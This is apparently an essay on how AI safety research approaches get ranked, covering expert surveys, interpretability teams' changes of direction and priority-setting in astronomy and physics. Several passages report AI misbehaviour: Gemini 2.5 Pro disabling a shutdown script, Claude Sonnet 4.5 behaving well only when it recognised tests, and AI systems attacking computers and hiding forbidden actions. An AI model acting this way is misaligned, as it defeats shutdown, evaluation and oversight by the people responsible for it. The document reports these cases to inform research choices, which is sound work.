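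| Exchange of support | Topics with a specialist in the group stay in, while similar topics without one drop out | The list is just as long when nobody in the group has a topic to promote |
| The price of criticism | People criticise approaches anonymously that they praise under their own names | They are equally critical, or equally kind, in both |
| No request for a ranking | Similar groups rank when a sponsor asks them to | A sponsor asks for a ranking and gets a list |
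| No fixed budget | Large groups rank when they have to divide a fixed sum | They divide the sum almost equally |
| Too little knowledge | Experts who answer privately decline to rank, give similar scores to everything or often change their answers | They give clear and stable rankings that resemble one another |
| Different dangers | Rankings converge when everyone considers the same danger | They differ just as much as before |
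| Diplomacy | Groups without rival governments or companies rank more often than mixed groups of the same size | They publish lists just as often |

Some of these observations fit more than one explanation. For example, experts who give widely different rankings in an anonymous survey may expect different dangers or know too little, and either kind of disagreement would leave little for a unanimous document to include. A survey and a conference report may also differ because survey respondents are asked for scores and conference participants may not be.

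Conference organisers could test the effect of sign-on more directly with little extra work. They could ask contributors to score the topics anonymously before anyone sees a draft, then ask them to agree on a ranking for publication.

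## What happens when AI safety experts are asked to rank?

Experts who answer separately and anonymously do rank approaches, at least roughly. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents rated testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring AI agents well above formal verification and deep learning theory. The exact order is much less reliable because many scores depend on three or four people.

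### How the survey worked

To supply the ranking that earlier overviews lacked, O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area, giving 546 assessments, or about five per area.

Respondents first chose the categories they knew about. They then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

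- **Importance:** Resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact of more than $10 billion.
- **Tractability:** An additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

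Respondents could also answer "don't know" or skip an area. The promise score is an area's mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so it ranges from 1 to 25.

The researchers left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had chosen to rate them on one or both questions. This removed every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. An area's absence from the ranking doesn't suggest that the experts thought poorly of it.

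### The top and bottom of the ranking

The table shows the first five and last five of the remaining 76 areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
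| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and overseeing AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
| 73 | Stopping attackers from reconstructing a model through its answers | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
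| 74 | Why oversized networks can still generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Built-in biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training algorithms search for good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The six example approaches from earlier sections are spread widely across the ranking. Some correspond to several areas, and where those areas' ranks differ a lot, this table shows a high-ranked one and a low-ranked one.

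| Approach | Closest area in the survey | Rank | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | 2 | 20.22 |
| Monitoring | Monitoring and overseeing AI agents | 4 | 19.70 |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying the methods | 13 | 17.50 |
| Interpretability | Analysing features and circuits inside a network | 60 | 10.86 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate | 32 | 14.35 |
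| Scalable oversight | Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 69 | 8.68 |
| Formal verification | Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 11.80 |
| Machine unlearning | Targeted changes to a model's behaviour, including unlearning | 67 | 9.00 |

The two results for interpretability resemble the view in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that the main goal is to find out whether new techniques are useful in practice. Unlearning did much worse in the survey than one might expect from its place among the Consensus's urgent directions. However, only four or five people rated it, and the area also covers other ways of adjusting a model.

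The survey's eight authors also gave funding advice. They suggested spending under $10 million in the first two years on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight tools and test environments for multiple agents, then more than $10 million in the following three years on security for AI systems and infrastructure. This is closer to allocating effort, the fifth level of prioritising, than anything in the Singapore editions. However, the advice on scalable oversight fits the ranking poorly unless it refers to monitoring agents, since debate was the highest-ranked area in the scalable oversight category.

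### Important, but not for $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues reported that experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Their table of the largest gaps between importance and tractability has nine areas, six of which concern security:

- controlling access to a model's weights (importance 4.75, tractability 2.75)
- securing the supply chain for hardware and software (4.57, 3.00)
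- storing weights and encryption keys safely (4.50, 3.25)
- running models in isolated, confidential computing environments (4.57, 3.43)
- stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere (4.00, 2.75)
- detecting altered models or poisoned training data (4.00, 3.00)

Two more concern understanding models: how language models reason (5.00, 3.50) and how to get a model to reveal what it knows (4.25, 3.25). The ninth is iterated distillation and amplification (4.00, 3.22), a way of using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones. It is probably the one missing from the count of eight, because the researchers describe all eight as either security engineering or deep understanding of models.

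"Not tractable" is a strong description of these scores, since 3 is neutral and the lowest score here is 2.75. Research on how language models reason came 12th overall, so it appears both among the most promising areas and among those called not tractable.

A low score for tractability may also be a reason to spend more. If $10 million is too little to secure a supply chain, $100 million might be enough, and the researchers recommended larger, longer programmes for these areas. Controlling access to weights ranked 44th by promise score, but that doesn't show that a government with a large security budget would do better to fund the 43 areas above it.

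### Where the experts agreed

The researchers measured disagreement as the variance of the ratings, averaged over the two questions. An even spread of answers across all five options would give a variance of about 2.

Experts agreed most on detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities, with a variance of 0.29 among 16 raters. The next lowest variances were for the security of systems with multiple agents (0.34), validating and applying interpretability methods (0.44), evaluation methodology (0.45), and monitoring AI agents (0.47). All five areas scored at least 4 on both questions, so the experts agreed that they were promising.

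The experts disagreed most about AI architectures built to be verifiable and robust (variance 2.80), followed by analysing features and circuits (2.56), data centre security (2.21), limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks (2.00), and two kinds of hardware security (1.95 and 1.93).

Average scores hide strong disagreement in these cases. Verifiable architectures averaged 3.92 for importance, but the published mean and variance imply that at least seven of the 12 raters gave the area a 5, while three or four gave it a 1 or 2. A document that includes only what everyone accepts could hardly rank this area high or low.

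### How much the order depends on a few people

The top area's importance score of 5.00 comes from three people who all gave it the maximum. If one of them had answered 3 instead, the area's mean importance would have been 4.33 and its promise score about 18.4, putting it sixth, behind cyber tests at 19.13. The same change by one of the nine people who rated monitoring of AI agents would have moved that area only from fourth to fifth.

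The difference between the top and the bottom is more robust. The last-placed area would still have been in the bottom ten if all three raters had scored its importance two points higher. The ranking is therefore decent evidence for broad tiers but weak evidence that the first area is better than the fifth.

A more serious problem is that different people rated different areas. The researchers recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and asked respondents to rate the areas they knew. This helps avoid uninformed ratings, since a cryptographer may know little about debate. But people often choose an area because they think it is important, and after years of working on it they may see opportunities that outsiders miss, or may overrate it. The survey's introduction also told respondents that the results would guide funders, which gave them a reason to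 rate their own area generously.

For example, every area in the category on interactions among multiple agents ranked in the top 30. This research may be unusually promising, or the seven or so people who rated it may have been enthusiasts. There is no way to tell from the survey, because it was anonymous and O'Brien and colleagues didn't record whether respondents worked on the areas they rated.

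Self-promotion can't explain everything, however. The three people who chose to rate the theory of deep learning gave its four areas mean importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67. Comparisons within a category are also more trustworthy than comparisons between categories, since they come from mostly the same people. About ten people picked scalable oversight as a category they knew, and they rated debate 4.10 for importance, compared with 3.10 for training on AI feedback.

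Another limitation is that experts can strongly agree that something would significantly reduce risk without specifying how much. Two areas could both deserve a 5 even if solving one would prevent ten times as much harm as solving the other. Multiplying the two scores therefore doesn't give the expected benefit of a grant, and a promise score of 20 doesn't mean an area is twice as good as one that scores 10.

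### Rating without giving anything up

Respondents to this survey scored each area independently, so they could give every area a 5. The mean importance score was above neutral for 65 of the 76 areas, and 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. The researchers call this optimism a strong signal for funders. It is more useful to a funder with new money to spend than to one who has to cut a programme to pay for another. Respondents also had no way to say that an area already had too much funding.

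*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026) came closer to forcing a choice. Its 59 respondents, who were attending a summit on existential risk, could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy and policy were near the top. People who work on safety can evidently rank their own field low when they have only three choices. But the survey treated technical safety as a single field, so a funder can't use it to choose between monitoring and interpretability.

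The attendees could also say that a risk should get fewer resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their mean rating was −0.14 for work on takeovers by misaligned AI and +0.78 for work on people using AI to seize power. Most of the negative answers came from those who didn't expect AI to be able to automate nearly all jobs until after 2032, which suggests that forecasts affect priorities a good deal.

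These results are hard to interpret, partly because the question about resources didn't specify a fixed budget. A commenter on the survey guessed that some respondents asked for more of everything while others tried to balance increases with cuts. The commenter also said the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, but one organiser replied that the answers still varied widely.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers another comparison between rating and choosing, this time for risks. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks, and the five highest mean scores were almost identical, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most.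 Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, about twice the 12.5% expected if choices were spread evenly.

The two methods ordered the risks differently. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but could choose any of the 24 as a top concern. A ranking of approaches might change similarly if the 53 respondents to the 2025 survey had to choose three areas from the whole list.

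Two other recent studies cover related questions. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) is a two-round Delphi study of 29 European experts on AI policy, and its first round aimed to identify the issues they disagreed on most. Interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research. The interviewer warned that this was a personal reading of loosely structured conversations, so the enthusiasm for interpretability doesn't necessarily conflict with its mixed results in the 2025 survey.

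### When researchers compare proposals

If experts know which research is better, they should tend to agree when they compare the same two pieces of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports evidence on this, collected while building a test of how well AI models judge safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 AI-written project proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

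Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement across all judgements was no higher afterwards, at 49%. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, others who had not taken part in it agreed 68% of the time.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that experts match these preferences 77% of the time. Suppose researcher A gives one proposal a 4 and another a 2. For each proposal, they pick a score at random from the two researchers who rated it but didn't discuss it with A. It counts as a match if the first proposal again gets the higher score. The two scores may come from different people, neither of whom compared the proposals directly. They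 exclude ties, which leaves 85 of the 92 pairs.

The 77% figure therefore measures how often experts agree on fairly clear cases, not how often they are right. It might be too low, because some people score more harshly than others. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The sample is also narrow, because two of the ten researchers provided 65 of the 92 preferences.

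People who often disagree may still know something. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that two people independently find it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% would then mean that each is right about 80% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. A majority of 11 people who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 80% of the time, so pooling their judgements could still produce a useful ranking. But 53% is so close to chance that the researchers may have been guessing, and some of their agreement could come from shared mistakes.

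The recorded discussions show why they disagreed. Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations.
- In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.
- In 37%, the cause was a misreading, confusing text, an unclear link to the question behind the proposal, or ignorance of earlier work.
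- The remaining 19% had other causes.

Better evidence could settle the disagreements about facts, and more careful reading could remove many in the third group. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. People who spent a day on each might agree more often, though more reading wouldn't settle how much weight to give novelty.

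These were also proposals for four-month projects, not whole approaches. Choosing between two similar experiments could be harder than choosing between monitoring and the theory of deep learning, which differ more. But a whole approach could also be harder to judge than a specific plan, because it includes good and bad projects that nobody has thought of yet. The result should make us doubt fine distinctions in any ranking, but it doesn't show that experts can't sort approaches into tiers.

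### Not knowing, or not saying so together

If experts didn't know enough to rank approaches, we would expect them to give everything similar scores in a private survey. Scores in the 2025 survey ranged from 4.67 to 21.25, and respondents made clear distinctions even within the categories they had chosen. Ignorance is a good explanation for why nobody has put the 57 or more topics of the 2025 Singapore Consensus in exact order, but a poor one for why the document has no tiers at all. Monitoring and dangerous-capability tests could probably have gone into a top tier without much controversy.

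Some other approaches would have been harder to sort into tiers. Experts in the survey disagreed most about verifiable architectures and the analysis of features and circuits. These areas belong to the two example approaches that the 2026 Singapore Consensus left out of its urgent directions without saying why. We would expect this omission if its writers avoided judgements that contributors would dispute, although they may also have thought that neither approach was urgent.

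The Delphi study is the best evidence that many people can co-author a ranking. It has more than 180 authors, many of whom were on the panel. They include Stephen Casper, who co-wrote three of the unranked open-problems papers, and Ben Bucknall, a lead author of the one on technical governance. The co-authors didn't have to agree on the order of the risks, because Saeri and colleagues calculated it from anonymous ratings.

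That study ranked risks, and people may care less about where a risk ranks than about where the approach they work on ranks. Saeri and colleagues say a separate Delphi study could assess the effectiveness and tractability of ways to reduce the risks. If its panellists were also asked to sign the results, the study would show whether safety researchers will sign a ranking that places their own approach near the bottom.

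## Who does say that an approach deserves less effort?

The clearest negative recommendations come from small teams criticising work in their own field. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a popular interpretability tool wasn't useful enough to justify what the field was investing in it. Interpretability is the best example for comparing what different kinds of authors say, because several teams have publicly changed their minds about it and others have argued back.

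### What Google DeepMind's team cut

The team had wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which means using a network's internal computations to work out what algorithms it has learned. It now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of very capable AI, and measures its progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for a future goal. In one task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group tries to discover what it is.

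The team also cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for sparse dictionary learning. It had spent much of 2024 on them, judging them largely by how accurately they could reproduce a network's internal activity with few components. It later decided this was a mistake, because nobody knew what a given improvement in accuracy would let researchers do.

Proxy tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable components would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly on unlearning. They did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model tracks which people it has stored facts about. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for open-ended discovery, but that researchers who already know what they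 are looking for should build a dataset to study it.

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a steering vector, a direction in that activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, they did not beat this much simpler method.

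The example supports moving effort within interpretability more than leaving the field, because the method that worked also changed a model's internal activity. A second example reflects less well on the field, because researchers fixed the problem without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and told it that shutdown took priority, after which it always complied.

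### How far the recommendation goes

Google DeepMind's team made two explicit negative recommendations about the whole field. One was its verdict on sparse autoencoders. The other concerned curiosity-driven basic science, which the team expected to be "over-represented relative to its value" because many researchers find that work the most appealing.

The team was more cautious about complete reverse-engineering. It called this "one bet among several" and said it was not claiming that such work should stop, only that the next interpretability researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. A funder can learn from this which way to move money, but not how much. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was blunter, describing the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

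The eight authors published their advice despite disagreeing about how much to prioritise basic science. They could do this because people can agree that an approach gets too much effort without agreeing on the right amount. If half of a field's researchers do basic science, and three colleagues think the right share is 10%, 20% and 30%, they can't agree on an allocation, but they can all sign a statement that the share should fall. A negative recommendation may therefore be easier to agree on than a ranking, as long as nobody in the group thinks the current share is right or too low. That condition may well hold for eight people with similar jobs, but at a conference of a hundred, somebody will probably think their own field needs more effort.

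Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai co-wrote the 2025 open-problems paper on interpretability (Sharkey and colleagues) with 26 others. It criticised sparse dictionary learning but didn't advise anyone to do less of it. Eleven months later, the same three and five others did give that advice. They may have felt freer in a smaller group from a single employer. But they had also seen more evidence by then, including the Sonnet 4.5 tests, and they were explaining a decision about their own work instead of surveying a field. The change fits the idea that needing many people to sign on discourages negative recommendations, but these other differences could explain it just as well.

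### Anthropic changes its own plans

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

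One reason was that the old goal had proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern a growing need for other work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why, and examining what a model was "thinking" at the time can help.

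The team has also had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that uses two copies of the model. The first describes a pattern of activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the pattern. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

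But training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the shift towards practical work, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a description, and that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. The researchers did check their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

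A team's decision to drop a project is weaker evidence than a statement that the field should drop it. Anthropic's team can study the company's most advanced models and investigate incidents soon after they happen. A university group usually can't, so it might reasonably take up the long-term research that Anthropic has set aside.

When large teams leave an approach, an extra dollar spent on it can even do more good than before. If the benefits of research grow with the square root of spending, cutting spending to a quarter doubles the benefit of each additional dollar. But this assumes that the approach is still as promising. If a team left because it learned that the work was harder than expected, others should expect less from the approach too. Lindsey's update gives both kinds of reason, so a funder could take it as modest evidence against full reverse-engineering but shouldn't assume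 that Anthropic wants everyone else to stop.

### The case for continuing

Nick Cammarata makes the strongest recent case for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up too early on studying individual neurons, the basic units of a network.

They gave up because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders were meant to do that.

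Cammarata thinks the field, including himself, misread this evidence. When he retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, nearly all the neurons in its last layer went from almost unreadable to easy to interpret. He also thinks many apparently unrelated responses develop from one another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

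In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his argument a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing".

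Other researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), found support for part of this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model has the same effect in two topics that have little in common. It promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

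Readable neurons don't necessarily make a whole computation easy to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, argues that only a small share of neurons matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this idea on 23 open models by switching off the weaker neurons until the models' prediction error rose by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the largest needed about 286,000. In some other model families, the number increased much less with model size.

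If 2–4% of those 286,000 neurons were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, researchers would still have about 6,000 to 11,000 left to explain for every token. They would also have to explain how the others work together. This may be why estimates of the field's progress differ so much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internal computation. That estimate is compatible with most neurons having one main job, because knowing what each neuron does is not enough to understand what they do together. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

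Cammarata's argument weakens some of Google DeepMind's reasons for pessimism but not others. The team listed superposition and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, and both matter less if researchers can study neurons directly. But readable neurons wouldn't remove two other problems the team raised. Models now work through long chains of steps with outside tools, and when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which obscures what the disabled part did.

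The two sides agree more about sparse autoencoders than about interpretability as a whole. Google DeepMind's team thinks the field invested too much in sparse autoencoders for the results they gave, while Cammarata thinks researchers mostly didn't need to untangle networks. A funder who can't tell which side is right about the future of the field still has two reasons to be wary of another large grant for them.

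The practical evidence for neurons is mixed so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, though better than keyword searches. They could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they also helped uncover hidden behaviours. Google DeepMind proposes judging work by its success on useful tasks. By that standard, these results are enough to justify further work on neurons, but they don't show that full understanding is within reach.

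Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods on models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Interpretability can therefore help funders decide whether a different approach, such as unlearning, deserves less money.

### Objections to practical priorities

Some people think Google DeepMind's criteria would steer researchers away from the most important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them, especially if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Someone replies that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of incremental work the commenter dislikes.

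The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some fraction of the field to continue it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many researchers already do such work and how often it leads to something important, and nobody has those numbers. A field with 500 people doing basic science and ten investigating current models should probably move some people to the second group, even if it values breakthroughs highly. If the numbers were swapped, it should probably move some people to basic science.

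Another comment shows that published lists can hide negative judgements. The commenter says they had long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability and had "excluded interpretability in Unsolved Problems in ML Safety for this reason". That four-author paper from 2021 graded only the problems it included, so interpretability never received a low grade that its supporters could have disputed. The paper did include finding hidden functions in models, which is also a goal of interpretability, so the commenter's objection was to the approach and not to the problem.

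At least one person who worked on the 2021 paper had a clear negative view of a major approach, and expressed it there by leaving the approach out. This is some evidence against the idea that small teams are free to say what large groups can't. The same commenter thanked Nanda for writing about the change of direction because "most people pivot quietly".

### Funders, company lists and reviewers

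A funder has to choose, because it must turn down some applications. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals on technical AI safety in early 2025. It planned to spend about $40 million and described 21 research areas, several of them kinds of interpretability. It would do most of the comparing later, when it chose between proposals. An outsider could look at the resulting grants for signs of what the funder valued least, but an area may have received few grants because it attracted few good applicants.

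A large funder has good reasons to be careful about saying which approaches deserve less support. If it announced that it would no longer fund an approach, researchers might leave the field and other donors might withdraw too, even if the judgement rested on two employees' reading of the evidence. Someone with a good idea for rescuing the approach might also never apply. These risks are smaller if the funder says that it has a higher standard for proposals in some areas and explains why. Applicants would also waste less time on proposals that are unlikely to be funded.

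Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, suggests research for people outside the company. Its topics include evaluations, understanding how models think, monitoring, scalable oversight and unlearning. Anthropic doesn't pay for most of the work this list might inspire, so it had little need to choose between topics. Lindsey's update is more informative about priorities because it concerns how Anthropic uses its own staff, and more time on one project means less on another.

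Independent reviewers don't have to divide a research budget or defend a team's plans. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, a roughly annual overview of the field, gives rough headcounts for many research agendas and links to published criticism, but doesn't score the agendas. The first edition, in 2023, described the field's lack of common knowledge about what researchers had abandoned and why as a problem. Together, the headcounts and criticism are a good start for finding overcrowded areas, but readers still have to judge whether the criticism is right.

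### What each can afford to say

| Author | What the author controls | Who might take offence | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Its own researchers' time | Other builders of sparse autoencoders | Wants its new direction to look right |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Its own researchers' time | Few people, since it discusses only its own plans | Works for a company that needs monitors and investigations |
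| Cammarata at Goodfire | His own research | Researchers who rely on superposition | Works for a company whose business is interpretability |
| A large funder | Grants | Applicants and current grantees | May want past grants to look wise |
| A company advising outsiders | Very little of the work it recommends | Outside researchers it may want to hire | Benefits if others solve its problems |
| Independent reviewers | Only what they write | The people they review | Depends on where else they work |
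| A consensus conference | Only the text | Its own contributors | Many contributors work on the approaches listed |

Google DeepMind's team was unusually well placed to criticise sparse autoencoders. It had worked on them for much of 2024, so few people could accuse it of not understanding them, and it presented the episode partly as its own mistake. A consensus conference that said the same would have been criticising some of its contributors' current work.

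A wrong judgement here can misdirect research as well as cause offence. If Cammarata is right, a funder who acted on the pessimism about full understanding would have cut a promising field shortly before it became much easier. If he is wrong, his optimism could keep researchers on a project that won't help in time. His employer has more to gain from the optimistic answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to test his claims independently, but he was also willing to say that some of his own best-known research was mistaken.

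## Have other fields got broad groups to rank?

Other fields have got broad groups to rank research priorities. They usually collect suggestions from hundreds or thousands of people and then use a small panel or a scoring formula to set the order, so the whole group doesn't have to agree on it. Groups have found it harder to say what their field should do less of, although US astronomers have done it.

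### How US astronomers choose telescopes

Every ten years, the agencies that provide most federal money for US astronomy ask the National Academies, a private institution that advises the country on science, for a plan. In their instructions for the latest survey, Astro2020, the agencies asked for "ranking the highest priority research activities". The National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) records that they also wanted recommendations based on expected budgets, and rules for what to do if the money or the science changed.

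The survey went through five steps:

1. Astronomers sent in 867 short papers. More than 4,500 people contributed to the 573 papers about science, according to the National Academies, and the rest proposed projects or discussed the state of the profession.
2. Six science panels each picked four important questions and one area ripe for discovery.
3. Six programme panels assessed which projects could help answer those questions. They could suggest the best candidates, but their instructions did not ask them to rank.
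4. An outside contractor estimated the cost and risk of many of the leading projects.
5. A steering committee of 20 people read the panels' reports and decided.

The National Academies explain that the organisers looked for "broad and open-minded thinkers" and avoided advocates of particular missions. Some committee members sat in on the panels to pass information between the two groups, but could not vote there. The thousands of people who wrote papers had no vote at any stage, and nobody asked them to endorse the result.

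The committee ranked less than its instructions might suggest. It considered four concepts for large space telescopes and chose not to rank them. Its recommendations amounted to two tiers, with an $11 billion telescope for infrared, visible and ultraviolet light first, followed by preparatory work on a far-infrared and an X-ray telescope with equal priority. It also labelled some projects "highest priority" within their category, such as a programme of extremely large telescopes on the ground, but declined to rank the categories against each other.

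The National Science Foundation (NSF) told the survey committee that it would like an evaluation of certain projects run by its physics division, but that ranking them against astronomy projects "would not be helpful", because the two divisions have separate advisers and funding. The National Academies accordingly endorsed an upgrade to a neutrino detector and research for future gravitational wave detectors without ranking either. The same 20 people ranked projects where the sponsor wanted a ranking, so the size of the group can't explain the difference. The committee also had no budget figures for the physics division, so we can't tell whether the lack of a request or the lack of a budget mattered more.

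### A ranking for more than one budget

US particle physicists produced a fuller ranking. In November 2022, NSF and the Department of Energy asked the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) for a ten-year plan and specified two budgets. Under the tighter one, funding would grow by 2% a year, less than the 3% inflation the panel assumed. Under the baseline, funding would rise to levels set out in a 2022 law and then keep pace with inflation.

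P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024) describes how the roughly 30-member panel worked. In a long community planning exercise called Snowmass, physicists had already proposed projects that would together cost many times the available budget. The panel then held six town halls, which drew almost 2,800 registrations in total. It also met privately for a total of 14 days between late May and early August 2023. A separate group of project managers questioned the teams behind the most expensive proposals and gave the panel optimistic, middling and pessimistic cost estimates for each.

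The panel put finishing and running existing experiments first. It then ranked five major new projects, from highest to lowest priority:

1. telescopes in Chile and Antarctica to study the oldest light in the universe
2. a second phase of DUNE, an underground neutrino experiment
3. a contribution to a "Higgs factory" abroad, a collider for studying the Higgs boson
4. a very sensitive dark matter detector
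5. a larger version of IceCube, the neutrino detector at the South Pole

The panel also published a verdict on 18 possible construction projects under each budget and added a third, more generous budget of its own. The table shows the counts of those verdicts.

| Verdict | Tighter budget | Baseline | More generous budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or contribute | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Contribute later | 1 | 0 | 0 |
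| Build if a later review approves | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Research and development only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| No | 7 | 5 | 4 |

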